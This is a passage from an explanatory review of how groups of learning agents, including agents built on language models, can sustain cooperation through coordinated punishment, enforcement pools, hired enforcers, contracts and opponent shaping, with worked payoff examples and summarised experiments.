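Several people punished the same theft in 23% of cases when punishing cost everyone the same, and in 15% when the costs differed. In another condition with equal costs, punishing cost each person more than it recovered for them, but 44% of thefts were still punished by at least one person. Learners that maximise their own payoff would stop punishing in that condition, so results with people may overstate how often such agents would punish.

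Group size also affects people's volunteering less regularly than it would in equilibrium. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had participants play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of three to about a hundred. Volunteering did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups.

Copies of one program usually lose the same amount of reward by punishing, so there is no obvious choice of which copy should do it. Their designer could number them and make the lowest-numbered agent present responsible for punishing. Agents from different owners would first have to agree on the numbering, and each owner would prefer a high number for its own agent.

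### When too many punish

A single fine of 1.1 is enough to deter defection in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose all nine other players impose this fine on a defector, and each loses 1.1 by doing so. Punishing one defection then reduces the group's total payoff by 19.8. If the defector cooperates from then on, the group gains 2 per round and needs ten rounds to recover the loss. With a single punisher, the loss would be 2.2, which the group would recover in just over one round.

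The nine players could instead share the fine and impose about 0.12 each, but this leaves no reserve. Gradient learners respond to the average fine, which is still 1.045 if each punisher imposes its share 95% of the time. At 90%, the average falls to 0.99, and defecting again gives a higher payoff than cooperating. To avoid waste, a group therefore needs to know how many punishers it can rely on.

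Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, studied punishers who find out whether enough others will join them before they act. They argue that most models and experiments treat punishment as an uncoordinated individual reaction, and that the losses to punishers and their targets then often exceed the gains from cooperation. According to the ethnographic evidence they cite, people in real communities usually talk to each other first and punish only with broad support.

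Their model draws groups of 18 at random from a large population. In a group's first round:

1. Punishers pay to signal that they are willing to punish.
2. Everyone chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs c and produces a benefit b, which the group shares equally.
3. If at least t others have signalled, the punishers jointly punish every defector.

A punisher who sees fewer than t other signals defects and punishes nobody. Later rounds have no signals, and punishers base their decisions on how many others punished the last time somebody defected. A group stays together for 25 rounds on average.

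The target loses a fixed amount however many agents punish it, but each punisher loses less when more take part. Each of m punishers loses k/m^a, with a = 2 in the main calculations. With k = 1.5c, a lone punisher would lose 1.5c, while four would lose about 0.09c each, or 0.375c together. The rationale is that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to fight back.

When punishers are rare in the population, they lose only the cost of their signals, since they seldom find enough others to act. Their advantage comes from groups with exactly t + 1 punishers, where cooperation would collapse if any one of them withdrew. The pledges towards a shared reward in the previous section worked in the same way. In groups with more punishers, each would do better by leaving the punishing to the rest. If strategies spread according to their payoffs, the population can therefore settle at a stable mixture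 of punishers and non-punishers.

When the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, such a mixture exists only if t is at least 3. When the benefit is four times the cost, it exists for any t above zero. But a population without punishers is also stable, and a few punishers cannot take over if groups form at random. Boyd and colleagues show that a few punishers can take over if group members are slightly related, the benefit is four times the cost, and t is at most 3. For programs, the equivalent would be agents that meet copies of themselves somewhat more often than they would by chance.

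With a threshold of t = 3, four punishers out of 18 are enough for a group to achieve about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would allow. Agents that cooperate under threat but never punish don't undermine this result, because they replace the agents that neither cooperate at first nor punish, while the share of punishers stays about the same.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the total payoff that punishers give up to punish must fall as more agents punish. If a = 1, this total is the same for any number of punishers, and a much larger share of the population must punish before punishment becomes stable. Second, signalling must reduce an agent's payoff enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Otherwise an agent could signal, let others punish in response, and contribute nothing.

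Dong and colleagues' ten learning agents had no such signals, so when only three punished, one too few to deter a defector, they still paid to impose their fines. A rule to punish only if three others will do so would have spared them this cost. With exactly four punishers, the rule would also have made each one decisive. However, the cost per punisher in that game did not fall when more agents punished, so the game did not meet one of the two conditions.

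### Punishing the wrong players

Boyd and colleagues assume that an agent who signals willingness to punish will target a defector. But they cite several experiments, including one that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published in 2008, in which participants sometimes punished cooperative group members. The title of a later book chapter is an objection to their model on this point: *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014). Defectors who can punish could use the same signals to gather a quorum against cooperators.

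A few misdirected fines can cancel many well-directed ones, because a learner responds to the difference between the fines for its two actions. Suppose five players in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma each fine defectors 0.25. The total of 1.25 exceeds the gain of 1 from defecting, so it deters defection. If one of these five players fines cooperators instead, a defector is fined 1 in total and a cooperator 0.25. The difference of 0.75 is less than the gain from defecting, so the players learn to defect, even though four of the five punishers still fine defectors.

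Punishers may choose different targets because they want different things. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, used six economic games to separate the possible motives of 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Punishers may want to turn cheats into cooperators, level payoffs or improve their own relative position, and the last motive could give them reason to punish a cooperator. The most common strategy in the games was never to punish, so even a large group may contain few punishers, and they may disagree about whom to punish.

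### Competing for one agent

Economists call an agent that several parties try to influence a common agent, after a theory that Bernheim and Whinston published in 1986. Suppose an agent can do one of two jobs and doesn't mind which. One payer gains 4 from the first job, and another gains 3 from the second. If the payers acted together, they would choose the first job and could get it done for almost nothing. If they compete, the agent still does the first job, but the second payer is willing to offer up to 3, so the first has to offer slightly more and keeps less than 1 of its gain.

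With fines, the agent bears the loss when the parties disagree. If one party fines it 2 for doing the first job and the other fines it 2 for doing the second, the agent loses 2 whichever job it does, so it can't learn from the fines which job to prefer.

### Several agents shaping the same learners

Agents can also influence learners without paying or fining them. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on how other agents learn. A shaper might cooperate after its partner cooperates and defect after its partner defects, which teaches the partner to cooperate. In an N-player Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player cannot defect against one co-player without hurting all the others.

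Shaper, a two-player method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), uses a neural network whose memory persists across the many episodes in which its co-player learns. The network's parameters change only after all these episodes, so it can discover behaviour whose benefits appear slowly. In a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its co-player 21.5, while ordinary learners earned at most 7.0. Shaping can also exploit the co-player, as in the Coin Game, where the shaper earned 4.6 and its co-player lost 3.4.

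Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended Shaper to groups of three to five players. In each trial, the players met for 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds, and the ordinary learners updated after every episode. The four games differ in how many players have to cooperate:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperating co-player adds 2 to a player's payoff, and defecting always adds 1.
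- In Snowdrift, one player is enough to clear the road for everyone, and those who shovel share the cost. This is a volunteer's dilemma with shared costs.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, everyone receives 5 if enough players pay a cost of 3.
- In the Stag Hunt, hunters pay 3 each, and a hunt with enough hunters yields 6 per hunter, which all players share equally.

A single shaper among ordinary learners generally improved total welfare, but its advantage shrank as the number of co-players grew. It exploited its co-players in every three-player game, but less reliably in larger groups. It had particular difficulty in the Tragedy of the Commons and the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is beneficial only if a majority cooperates.

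This decline has a different cause from the shrinking rewards in the previous section. In Souly and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each co-player's cooperation is worth 2 to the shaper in a group of any size, so adding players does not reduce what the shaper can gain from influencing each learner. Difficulty also depended on the share of players who had to cooperate. The Tragedy of the Commons required three cooperators out of four players in one version and three out of five in another. Players who act at random meet the first requirement 31% of the time and the second 50%, which makes the five-player game easier to learn.

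When several shapers played together, the outcome depended on the number of cooperators needed.

| Game | Cooperators needed | Effect of more shapers on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | one | positive |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | no minimum | best when about a third of the players are shapers |
| Tragedy of the Commons, Stag Hunt | a majority | no improvement |

In Snowdrift, additional shapers helped settle which ordinary learner would do the shovelling. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare fell when shapers outnumbered ordinary learners, because they exploited the few learners too heavily. In the two majority games, two shapers could coordinate in a group of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but coordination failed with more players or more shapers.

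This failure is partly due to the number of cooperators required. A project that needs three of five players to cooperate can succeed with at most two defectors. If three shapers all defect, the project fails however well they have trained the other two players, who are learners. The shapers therefore also need to coordinate with each other, a problem they cannot solve by influencing the learners.

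Souly and colleagues trained each group of shapers as a unit, keeping the groups that did best and never mixing members between groups. This should have made it easier for shapers to settle into complementary roles, so shapers that different owners train separately might coordinate even less well. The evidence comes from only five runs per condition and groups of at most five players.

Some later methods need less information about the other agents. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule that, once trained, uses only an agent's own experience and payoffs. It achieved the best average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, but all the games had two players.

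Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, report better results in a larger group. They used a climate simulation that has five companies and three investors by default. Companies can spend money on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them. An ordinary learner judges an action by its advantage Aᵢ, which is how much better the action is for the learner than its average behaviour. In this method, called Advantage Alignment, agent i instead uses

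Aᵢ + βγHᵢ · Σ_{j≠i} Aⱼ,

where Hᵢ is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting less, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the agent has recently done better than expected, it favours actions that help the others. If it has done worse, it favours actions that harm them.

Agents trained in this way produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with strong incentives to invest in greener companies. They also spent less on reducing climate risk, which suggests they timed or directed the spending better. But the original simulation was hardly a social dilemma, and Duque and colleagues had to make spending on climate risk 70 times as effective to turn it into one.

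With two players, a poor recent result can only come from the other player or from chance, so retaliation has an obvious target. In a group of eight, Hᵢ in the formula is still a single number that applies to all seven co-players. An agent that has done badly because of one defector therefore learns to favour actions that harm the seven as a group, including those that cooperated.

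## Ways to keep enforcement going

In Dong and colleagues' public goods game, punishment died out because punishers earned slightly less than contributors who left the punishing to others. Researchers have tried several ways to close this gap, most of which need some help from outside the group.

### Punishing those who don't punish

The most direct remedy is to also fine contributors who free-ride by not punishing. In a second version of the game by Dong and colleagues, each punisher fines these contributors 0.2, the same as defectors, and loses 0.035 per fine. In the earlier example of four punishers, five contributors and one defector, a contributor's payoff falls from 1.70 to 0.90, while a punisher still earns 1.49.

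This creates what the paper calls a "safe region", a set of starting points from which learners reach stable cooperation. The paper presents three runs. One reached stable cooperation, and the other two fell back into the old cycle of contributing, defecting and staying out.

The payoffs explain why the starting point matters. Defectors and non-punishing contributors now face the same fine, so if everyone takes part, contributing without punishing always earns 0.7 less than defecting. That leaves defecting and punishing, and punishing earns more only if at least five of the other nine agents also punish. With fewer punishers, learners drift towards defection, much as they do in the group Stag Hunt.

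The standard objection is that agents can also free-ride on the punishment of non-punishers. An agent could fine defectors but spare the contributors who don't punish. In a group with six full punishers and four such contributors, this would save it 0.14 per round. Deterring it would take a third level of punishment, which would need a fourth, and so on. Dong and colleagues' model avoids this regress by assuming that punishers fine both defectors and non-punishing contributors, or neither.

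The model also assumes that punishers can recognise a non-punisher even when nobody has defected. But in that case there is nothing to punish, so punishers and non-punishers behave identically. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2010) makes the more cautious assumption that peer punishers can identify a non-punisher only if the group contains a defector. In its model, where players copy whoever earns more and rarely try anything new, fining non-punishers made no difference to how peer punishment fared in the long run.

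Even where the remedy works, it can enforce a harmful rule as easily as a useful one. Boyd and Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

### Making similar agents enforce alike

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others who resemble them. Dong and colleagues turned it into a learning rule under which agents that act alike also learn to reward and punish alike. In the public goods game, punishers and ordinary contributors act alike because both contribute, so the rule pushes each agent towards whichever of the two strategies is more common among the others.

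In the version without fines for non-punishers, the gradient for punishing minus the gradient for only contributing becomes

−(k/n) Σ_{j≠i} θ_j,D + 2λ · s · min(θ_i,C, θ_i,P).

The first term is the same temptation as before to leave punishing to others. The second term is the effect of homophily, where θ_i,C and θ_i,P are agent i's probabilities of only contributing and of punishing, and λ = 0.2 is the strength of homophily. The sign s is +1 if the others punish more often than they only contribute, and −1 if they punish less often. If the others mostly punish and each defect 10% of the time, the temptation is about −0.03. For an agent that punishes 45% of the time and only contributes 45% of the time, homophily adds 0.18, so the agent learns to punish more.

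The added term is at most 0.2, which is too little to outweigh the temptation if the others defect more than about 63% of the time. Where ordinary contributors outnumber punishers, s is negative and homophily speeds up the free-riding, so homophily can only protect a majority of punishers that already exists. The share of starting points that led to cooperation rose with λ but levelled off at about 40%.

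For games with many moves, Dong and colleagues gave each agent one function for choosing its moves and another for choosing whether to reward, punish or ignore each of the others. An extra loss term, which training tries to make small, links the agents' incentives:

Lᵢ = −Σ_{j≠i} S(i, j) · Σ_{k≠i,j} log pᵢ(a_{j→k})

S(i, j) is 1 if agents i and j have recently behaved alike and 0 otherwise. A clustering algorithm computes this from what they did in the last ten time steps, such as how much they harvested and cleaned. The action a_{j→k} is what j did to a third agent k, and pᵢ is the probability that i would have done the same. Suppose i and j are both harvesters, and j rewards a cleaner. This adds 1.10 to i's loss if i is equally likely to reward, punish or ignore the cleaner, but only 0.11 if i would reward the cleaner 90% of the time.

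The term needs a third agent, so it vanishes in a group of two, where second-order free-riding doesn't arise anyway.

The experiments used Cleanup and Harvest, with five runs for each method and group size.

| Game | With homophily | Without homophily | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 3 agents | stable cooperation | lower total reward | LIO also learned to cooperate |
| Cleanup, 5 agents | stable cooperation | worse than every other method | agents averse to inequality cooperated on and off |
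| Cleanup, 10 agents | stable cooperation | worse than every other method | LIO less effective than with 3 |
| Harvest, 10 agents | stable cooperation | lower total reward | agents averse to inequality did not learn to cooperate |

Dong and colleagues divide learning in the five-agent Cleanup game into four phases. For the first 2 million time steps, the agents explored and only occasionally rewarded a cleaner. In the second phase, until about 3.3 million steps, they free-rode as described earlier. In the third, homophily began to take effect, and agents near the apples rewarded those that cleaned and punished those that stood beside the waste without cleaning it. In the fourth, from about 3.9 million steps, three agents harvested and two cleaned, and the harvesters provided all the rewards.

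During training, when agents learned which incentives to give, they ignored the ones they received. When the researchers had agents count these incentives too, the agents learned to keep rewarding each other whatever they did, and performance fell sharply in every game.

According to Dong and colleagues, homophily avoids dilemmas at higher levels and doesn't require agents to tell cooperation from defection. Both claims depend on a designer who builds the homophily term into every agent. Suppose the agents in the public goods game have different owners, and one owner removes the term. If the other agents keep punishing and defect in 10% of rounds, that owner's agent saves 0.03 per round by not punishing, and cooperation continues. Every other owner has the same reason to remove the term, so the owners now have an incentive to free-ride on each other. The designer also had to know that harvesting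 and cleaning were the behaviours to compare, even if the agents did not.

A developer who controls all the agents doesn't face this problem, but could also train them on the group's total reward instead of using homophily. Homophily may still be the better choice, because agents that learn from their own payoffs avoid the noise of a shared reward. Dong and colleagues compared homophily with LIO, ordinary selfish learners, agents averse to inequality, and agents rewarded for influencing each other, but not with agents trained on the group's total reward.

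### Paying before anyone defects

Because the members of a punishment pool pay in advance, anyone who doesn't pay stands out even if nobody defects.

In Yamagishi's 1986 experiments, participants could pay into a fund that punished the group's lowest contributor. Contributions rose, but *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) reports that the groups were better off overall only under some cost schemes. Later descriptions disagree on when participants paid into the fund, and so on whether this was pool punishment in the strict sense. Sigmund and colleagues write that they paid before contributing to the public good, whereas Andreoni and Gee write that they paid afterwards. Yamagishi also repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four in North America and obtained the same main results. The American participants cooperated more than the Japanese when there was no sanctioning system, but he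 did not find the expected difference in how much they would pay for one.

Sigmund and colleagues' model pits pool punishment against peer punishment. Groups of five are drawn at random from a population of 100. Each player can contribute 1, which is tripled and split equally among the other four, so everyone earns 2 if all contribute. A player can also stay out and earn 1. Pool punishers contribute and pay a further 0.7 in advance, and each such payment raises the fine for every free-rider in the group by 0.7. Peer punishers contribute and then pay 0.7 to fine each defector 0.7.

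The table shows what a fifth player earns when the other four are pool-punishers.

| Fifth player's choice | Fines for defectors only | Fines for non-payers too |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and pay into the pool | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute only | 2 | −0.8 |
| Defect | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stay out | 1 | 1 |

If the pool fines only defectors, a player gains 0.7 by contributing to the public good without paying into the pool. Others copy this player, the pool runs out of money and defection returns. In the long run, players who pay into the pool (pool-punishers) make up only one seventh of the population. If the pool also fines players who don't pay into it, pool-punishers earn more than those players and take over almost completely.

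Once everyone contributes, peer punishers have no one to punish, so they earn as much as contributors who don't punish. Those contributors can then replace them only by chance, which takes a long time in a large population. Peer punishers therefore make up about 95% of the population in the long run, unless the punishment pool also fines those who don't pay into it, in which case pool punishment wins.

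The pool also stops the regress in this model. A single payment funds the fines for both defectors and non-payers, so a member cannot pay for one and leave the other to someone else. But members must pay every round, even when nobody defects. Players in the pool earn 1.3 each, while peer punishers who face no defectors earn 2. The gain from cooperating rather than staying out therefore falls from 1 to 0.3.

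In return, the pool that fined non-payers withstood much more random strategy switching. Without the fines, cooperation broke down once players switched at random in about 1% of updates. Tolerating random switches matters for learning agents because they keep exploring.

When participation was compulsory, neither form of punishment could become established, and in the long run the population consisted of defectors. Letting players stay out starts the same cycle as in Dong and colleagues' game, and that cycle gives small groups of punishers a chance to do well enough for others to copy them.

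Gradient learners who must take part would need to start out paying often enough to make paying worthwhile. In a group of five, contributing and paying into the pool costs 1.7, and each of the other four players who pays adds 0.7 to the fine for defecting. Paying beats defecting only if the others pay more than 61% of the time. With ten players, the threshold falls to 27% because more players can add to the fine. This lower threshold depends on the generous assumption that one payment raises the fine for every free-rider, however many there are. A fixed budget would have to be divided among them.

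Sigmund and colleagues leave open how a group sets up its pool and who checks that the enforcers act honestly. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* finds that groups can adopt costly punishment by voting, but that the institution is at risk if the decision is made at a different scale from the public good. For example, several towns might share a river but each vote separately on whether to fund inspections.

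### Hiring one enforcer

The cost of enforcement depends on how much the enforcer has to do. Andreoni and Gee tested a cheap scheme in which a group hires an enforcer that fines only the lowest contributor.

In their experiment, each member of a group of four divided five tokens between a private account, which paid the member $3 per token, and a public account, which paid all four members $2 per token. Contributing a token therefore cost a member $1 and gained the group $5. The lowest contributor paid a fine of

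3 × (second-lowest contribution − lowest contribution) + 3 dollars.

If the four members contribute 5, 4, 3 and 1 tokens, the lowest contributor keeps two more tokens than the next lowest, worth $6, but pays a $9 fine and so ends up $3 behind that member. Contributing slightly more than the next lowest would have avoided the fine, but then someone else would be lowest and have the same reason to contribute more. Members who tie for lowest all pay, and if everyone contributes the same amount but less than five tokens, each pays $3. Full contribution is the only equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine there.

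The enforcer needs to know exact contributions only for the two lowest contributors. This resembles the fixed order of fines discussed earlier, in which the threat of one fine deters a whole group, except that here the agents' behaviour determines the order.

Hiring cost the group $2. Each member could offer up to $1 in advance and got the money back if the offers fell short. The researchers randomly regrouped the 192 participants in each of 20 periods. The table shows averages per person for the last ten periods.

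| Enforcement | Tokens contributed | Net earnings | Punishment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After ten periods without punishment* | | | |
| Enforcer imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 | $1.06 |
| Option to hire an enforcer | 4.16 | $35.44 | $1.35 |
| Peer punishment | 4.11 | $30.69 | $5.86 |
| *After ten periods of peer punishment* | | | |
| Peer punishment and option to hire | 3.67 | $31.87 | $2.45 |
| Peer punishment only | 2.33 | $22.89 | $4.74 |

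Groups hired the enforcer 85% of the time when they had no other way to punish, and 72% of the time when they could also punish each other. Among groups with both options, those that hired the enforcer spent about 70% less on peer punishment than those that didn't. Peer punishment alone led to nearly the same contributions as the option to hire alone, but cost over four times as much. The gap in earnings narrowed towards the end, so part of the enforcer's advantage may come from getting groups to cooperate sooner.

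The hiring fund is a public good, but few participants left it to others, and groups usually paid more than necessary. Andreoni and Gee suggest that the low price may explain this. With an enforcer, each member's predicted earnings rose by $25 for an average payment of $0.50, so paying was worthwhile for a member who saw even a 2% chance that their payment would be decisive. In the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player whose pledge towards a reward was decisive gained only 0.08. The experiment shows that people will fund an enforcer when the return is very high, but it leaves open whether they would fund one that costs most of what cooperation produces.

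The rule may also work less well for learners that explore widely. Suppose the other members each contribute a random amount between zero and five tokens. In a group of four, a learner then gains by contributing more only while its contribution is below about 2.3 tokens. In a group of ten with the same return per token, the limit is about 1.1, because somebody else is more likely to be last. Once contributions become similar, a small increase is enough to avoid last place, so learners again gain by contributing more. If agents can only cooperate or defect, all defectors tie for last place, so the enforcer has to fine all of them.

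The enforcer in the experiment was a computer program that always followed the rule. Andreoni and Gee note that a human enforcer might abuse the position, and that the enforcer's power should therefore stay fairly weak.

### Contracts that every agent accepts

A contract can make transfers of reward automatic, so that no agent has to give up anything to punish another. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a negotiation before the game. One agent proposes a contract that specifies transfers of reward for each situation and combination of actions. The transfers must sum to zero. If all agents accept, the contract applies throughout the game; otherwise, they play the original game. Agents can still choose any action under the contract, but nobody can break it because the transfers follow from whatever they do.

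In the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable contract would make each defector pay 1.1, shared among the cooperators. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy, so everyone earns 3 instead of 1, and no one has to pay because no one defects. The contract requires unanimous consent, so one refusal cancels it for everyone. This prevents any agent from free-riding on a contract among the others, however large the group.

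The main theorem is that in any game where the agents observe everything and can propose a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total payoff. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if every agent's strategy is a best response in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat not to clean the river even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

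The proof starts from what the proposer can get. The other agents will not accept less than they would earn without a contract, so the proposer's payoff is at most

W\* − Σ_{j≠i} Vⱼ,

where W\* is the highest possible total payoff and Vⱼ is what agent j earns if negotiations fail. Christoffersen and colleagues show that some contract reaches this limit, and that only one with the best possible total can do so. A self-interested proposer therefore chooses a contract that maximises the total.

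The proposer also keeps the entire gain. In the ten-player game, the highest total is 30, and each of the others would earn 1 without a contract. The proposer can charge each of them a signing fee of 2, which leaves them with 1 each and the proposer with 21. With two players, the proposer gets 5 and the other gets 1. Christoffersen and colleagues call this clearly unfair in some applications, though it doesn't matter when, for example, one owner has a whole fleet of robots.

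Zero-sum transfers don't contradict Holmström's theorem, because the contract can depend on who did what. A version of the contract theorem also covers contracts that don't observe the agents' actions, but the resulting situation must then reveal who deviated. Contracts must also be able to make large transfers. The general version allows transfers of up to R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward in a single step and γ is how much an agent values the next step relative to the current one. At γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times the largest reward.

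Consent is harder to get from learners than from the agents in the theorem. The table shows how often all agents accept if each decides independently.

| Each agent accepts | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 25% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Learning to accept is a group Stag Hunt, because accepting helps an agent only if all the others accept too. Suppose the ten-player contract gives each agent a gain of 2. If the others each accept half the time, accepting adds only 0.004 to an agent's average payoff, compared with 1 in a group of two. If the proposer keeps the whole gain, accepting adds nothing for the others, so the proposer would have to share some of it to give them a reason to learn to accept.

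Christoffersen and colleagues ran experiments with two, four and eight agents in games including a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.2, Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game. In the public goods game, an agent's private loss from contributing one unit rises from 0.4 with two agents to 0.85 with eight, so larger groups need larger transfers. They compared their method with selfish learning, a central controller that chose every agent's actions, and "gifting", in which agents can give away part of their reward at any time. Gifts are voluntary and come after the action, so they don't change the game's Nash equilibria.

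Ordinary deep reinforcement learning with contracts came close to the best possible result in several games. In complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest, a training procedure called MOCA came close to the central controller or did better in the same number of time steps. Where MOCA did better, the controller had probably not finished learning, because a fully trained controller could not do worse than separate agents.

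In the model, the agents get one offer, and refusing it ends the negotiation. If the proposer could make another offer, an agent might refuse the first to get better terms, and a larger group has more members who could try this. Later systems avoid this problem by having a principal, rather than the agents, write the terms and fund the payments (Ivanov and colleagues, 2024; Thoma and colleagues, 2026), but this brings back an outside planner.

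### What the group cannot supply itself

The remedies differ in how much they leave to someone outside the group.

| Remedy | Needed from outside | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for non-punishers | a way to see who would not punish, and enough punishers at the start | punishers |
| Homophily | a designer who changes every agent | agents that give incentives |
| Punishment pool | a body that fines defectors and non-payers | every payer, in every round |
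| Hired enforcer | an enforcer that follows a fixed rule | members who pay the fee |
| Contract | a system that records actions and moves rewards | defectors, and signers who pay a fee |

The planner of Baumann and colleagues has to do more than any of these outsiders, because it both works out the incentives and supplies them. A hired enforcer or a contract system only has to apply a rule, and can do so without information about how the agents learn. This makes it easier to use with agents from different owners, provided they trust it. Homophily requires the most access, because somebody has to modify every agent's training.

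An owner who doesn't trust the outsider would want its agent to be able to refuse. Researchers tested two remedies on deep-learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and only contracts let an agent refuse. If even one agent does, the whole group is left without enforcement.

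## Do incentives work on agents built on language models?

The agents in the earlier sections learn from reward, so a payment changes the numbers that determine their behaviour and they act slightly differently next time. In most current experiments with agents built on language models, a program describes the game to the model in words, asks for a decision and carries out the answer. The model's weights, the numbers set by its training, stay fixed throughout. An incentive therefore affects the agent's decisions through the text it is given, either in the rules or in a record of earlier rounds.

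Several premises of the earlier arguments fail for agents with fixed weights. Every term in the look-ahead planner's rule contains a player's step size ηᵢ, which is zero for these agents, so the planner would learn nothing. LIO and MetaGrad would fail for the same reason. But a planner that announces its incentives before the agents act can change what they do in the same round. It can then learn by trial and error, comparing welfare under different fines.

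Starting points also matter less for agents built on language models. In the ten-player Stag Hunt, gradient learners that start by joining 25% of the time learn to stay out, whereas an agent that reads the rules can join at once if it expects the others to do the same. An agent with fixed weights also does not learn second-order free-riding gradually, though it may reason its way to it in the first round.

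Agents built on language models face the same payoffs as gradient learners, and it is just as hard to find out who defected. Incentives also require the same resources. However, a gradient learner is built to increase its payoff, and a language model may not act that way. In Malenfant's test, GPT-5.6 Sol helped its partner only when helping raised its own payoff, while Fable 5 helped almost every time. Researchers therefore have to test whether a given model responds to incentives at all.

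### Choosing whether to have sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first joined one of two institutions, only one of which let its members reward and punish each other. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its institution's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally.

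Each member of the sanctioning institution had another 20 tokens to spend on sanctions. One token bought a reward of 1 or a punishment of 3. With all seven agents in the institution and no sanctions used, each earned 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Agents saw what others had done, but names changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

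| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary models* | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
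| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, all contributed less than every ordinary model. Agents using o1-mini abandoned the sanctioning institution and eventually contributed nothing. One agent's explanation was that contributing nothing maximised its payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation. With o3-mini, however, contributions rose with the reasoning effort setting, although the high setting had only one run, in which the agents swung between cooperating and defecting. The o1-preview model also had only one run, compared with five for the other models.

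In the human experiment that inspired the game, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o hardly punished. Its contributions can't have been a response to actual punishment, though the possibility of punishment may have mattered. The agents also chose whether to join the institution with sanctions, so a model inclined to cooperate may have both joined and contributed. The link between joining and contributing therefore does not show that sanctions raised contributions.

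Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested these models in early 2025, and the contrast between the two types has since faded. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Their prompts told agents to maximise their own points, which may explain part of the change but probably not all of it, because GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games under the same instruction.

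### An option to punish that did not help

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared people with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In one condition, players could then assign each other up to ten punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target.

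The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2, but lowered the agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The agents had less room to improve because their contributions did not decline over the rounds as people's do. Without punishment, the 7-billion-parameter version still contributed 15.6 tokens in the final round, slightly more than people did with punishment.

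Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low contributors, which would discourage cooperation. The largest model mostly punished low contributors. Retaliation does not explain the misdirected punishment, because agents that received more punishment in one round did not consistently punish more in the next. Calling the punishment a fee or a deduction made no consistent difference. Teo considers the pattern of who gets punished unstable and says it needs replication.

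The recorded amounts of punishment are a lower bound. The agents answered in free text, and Teo's program recorded a zero when it could not find a number.

The prompts may matter more. Teo's appendix reproduces them, and those that ask for a contribution never mention punishment. If agents in the punishment condition received the same text, they could notice punishment only through lower earnings in their record. An agent with fixed weights cannot respond to a threat it has not been told about. The largest version did respond to a rule stated in its prompt. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one than when it announced a fixed end. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how agents respond to punishment they have been warned about.

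### A manager with a punishment budget

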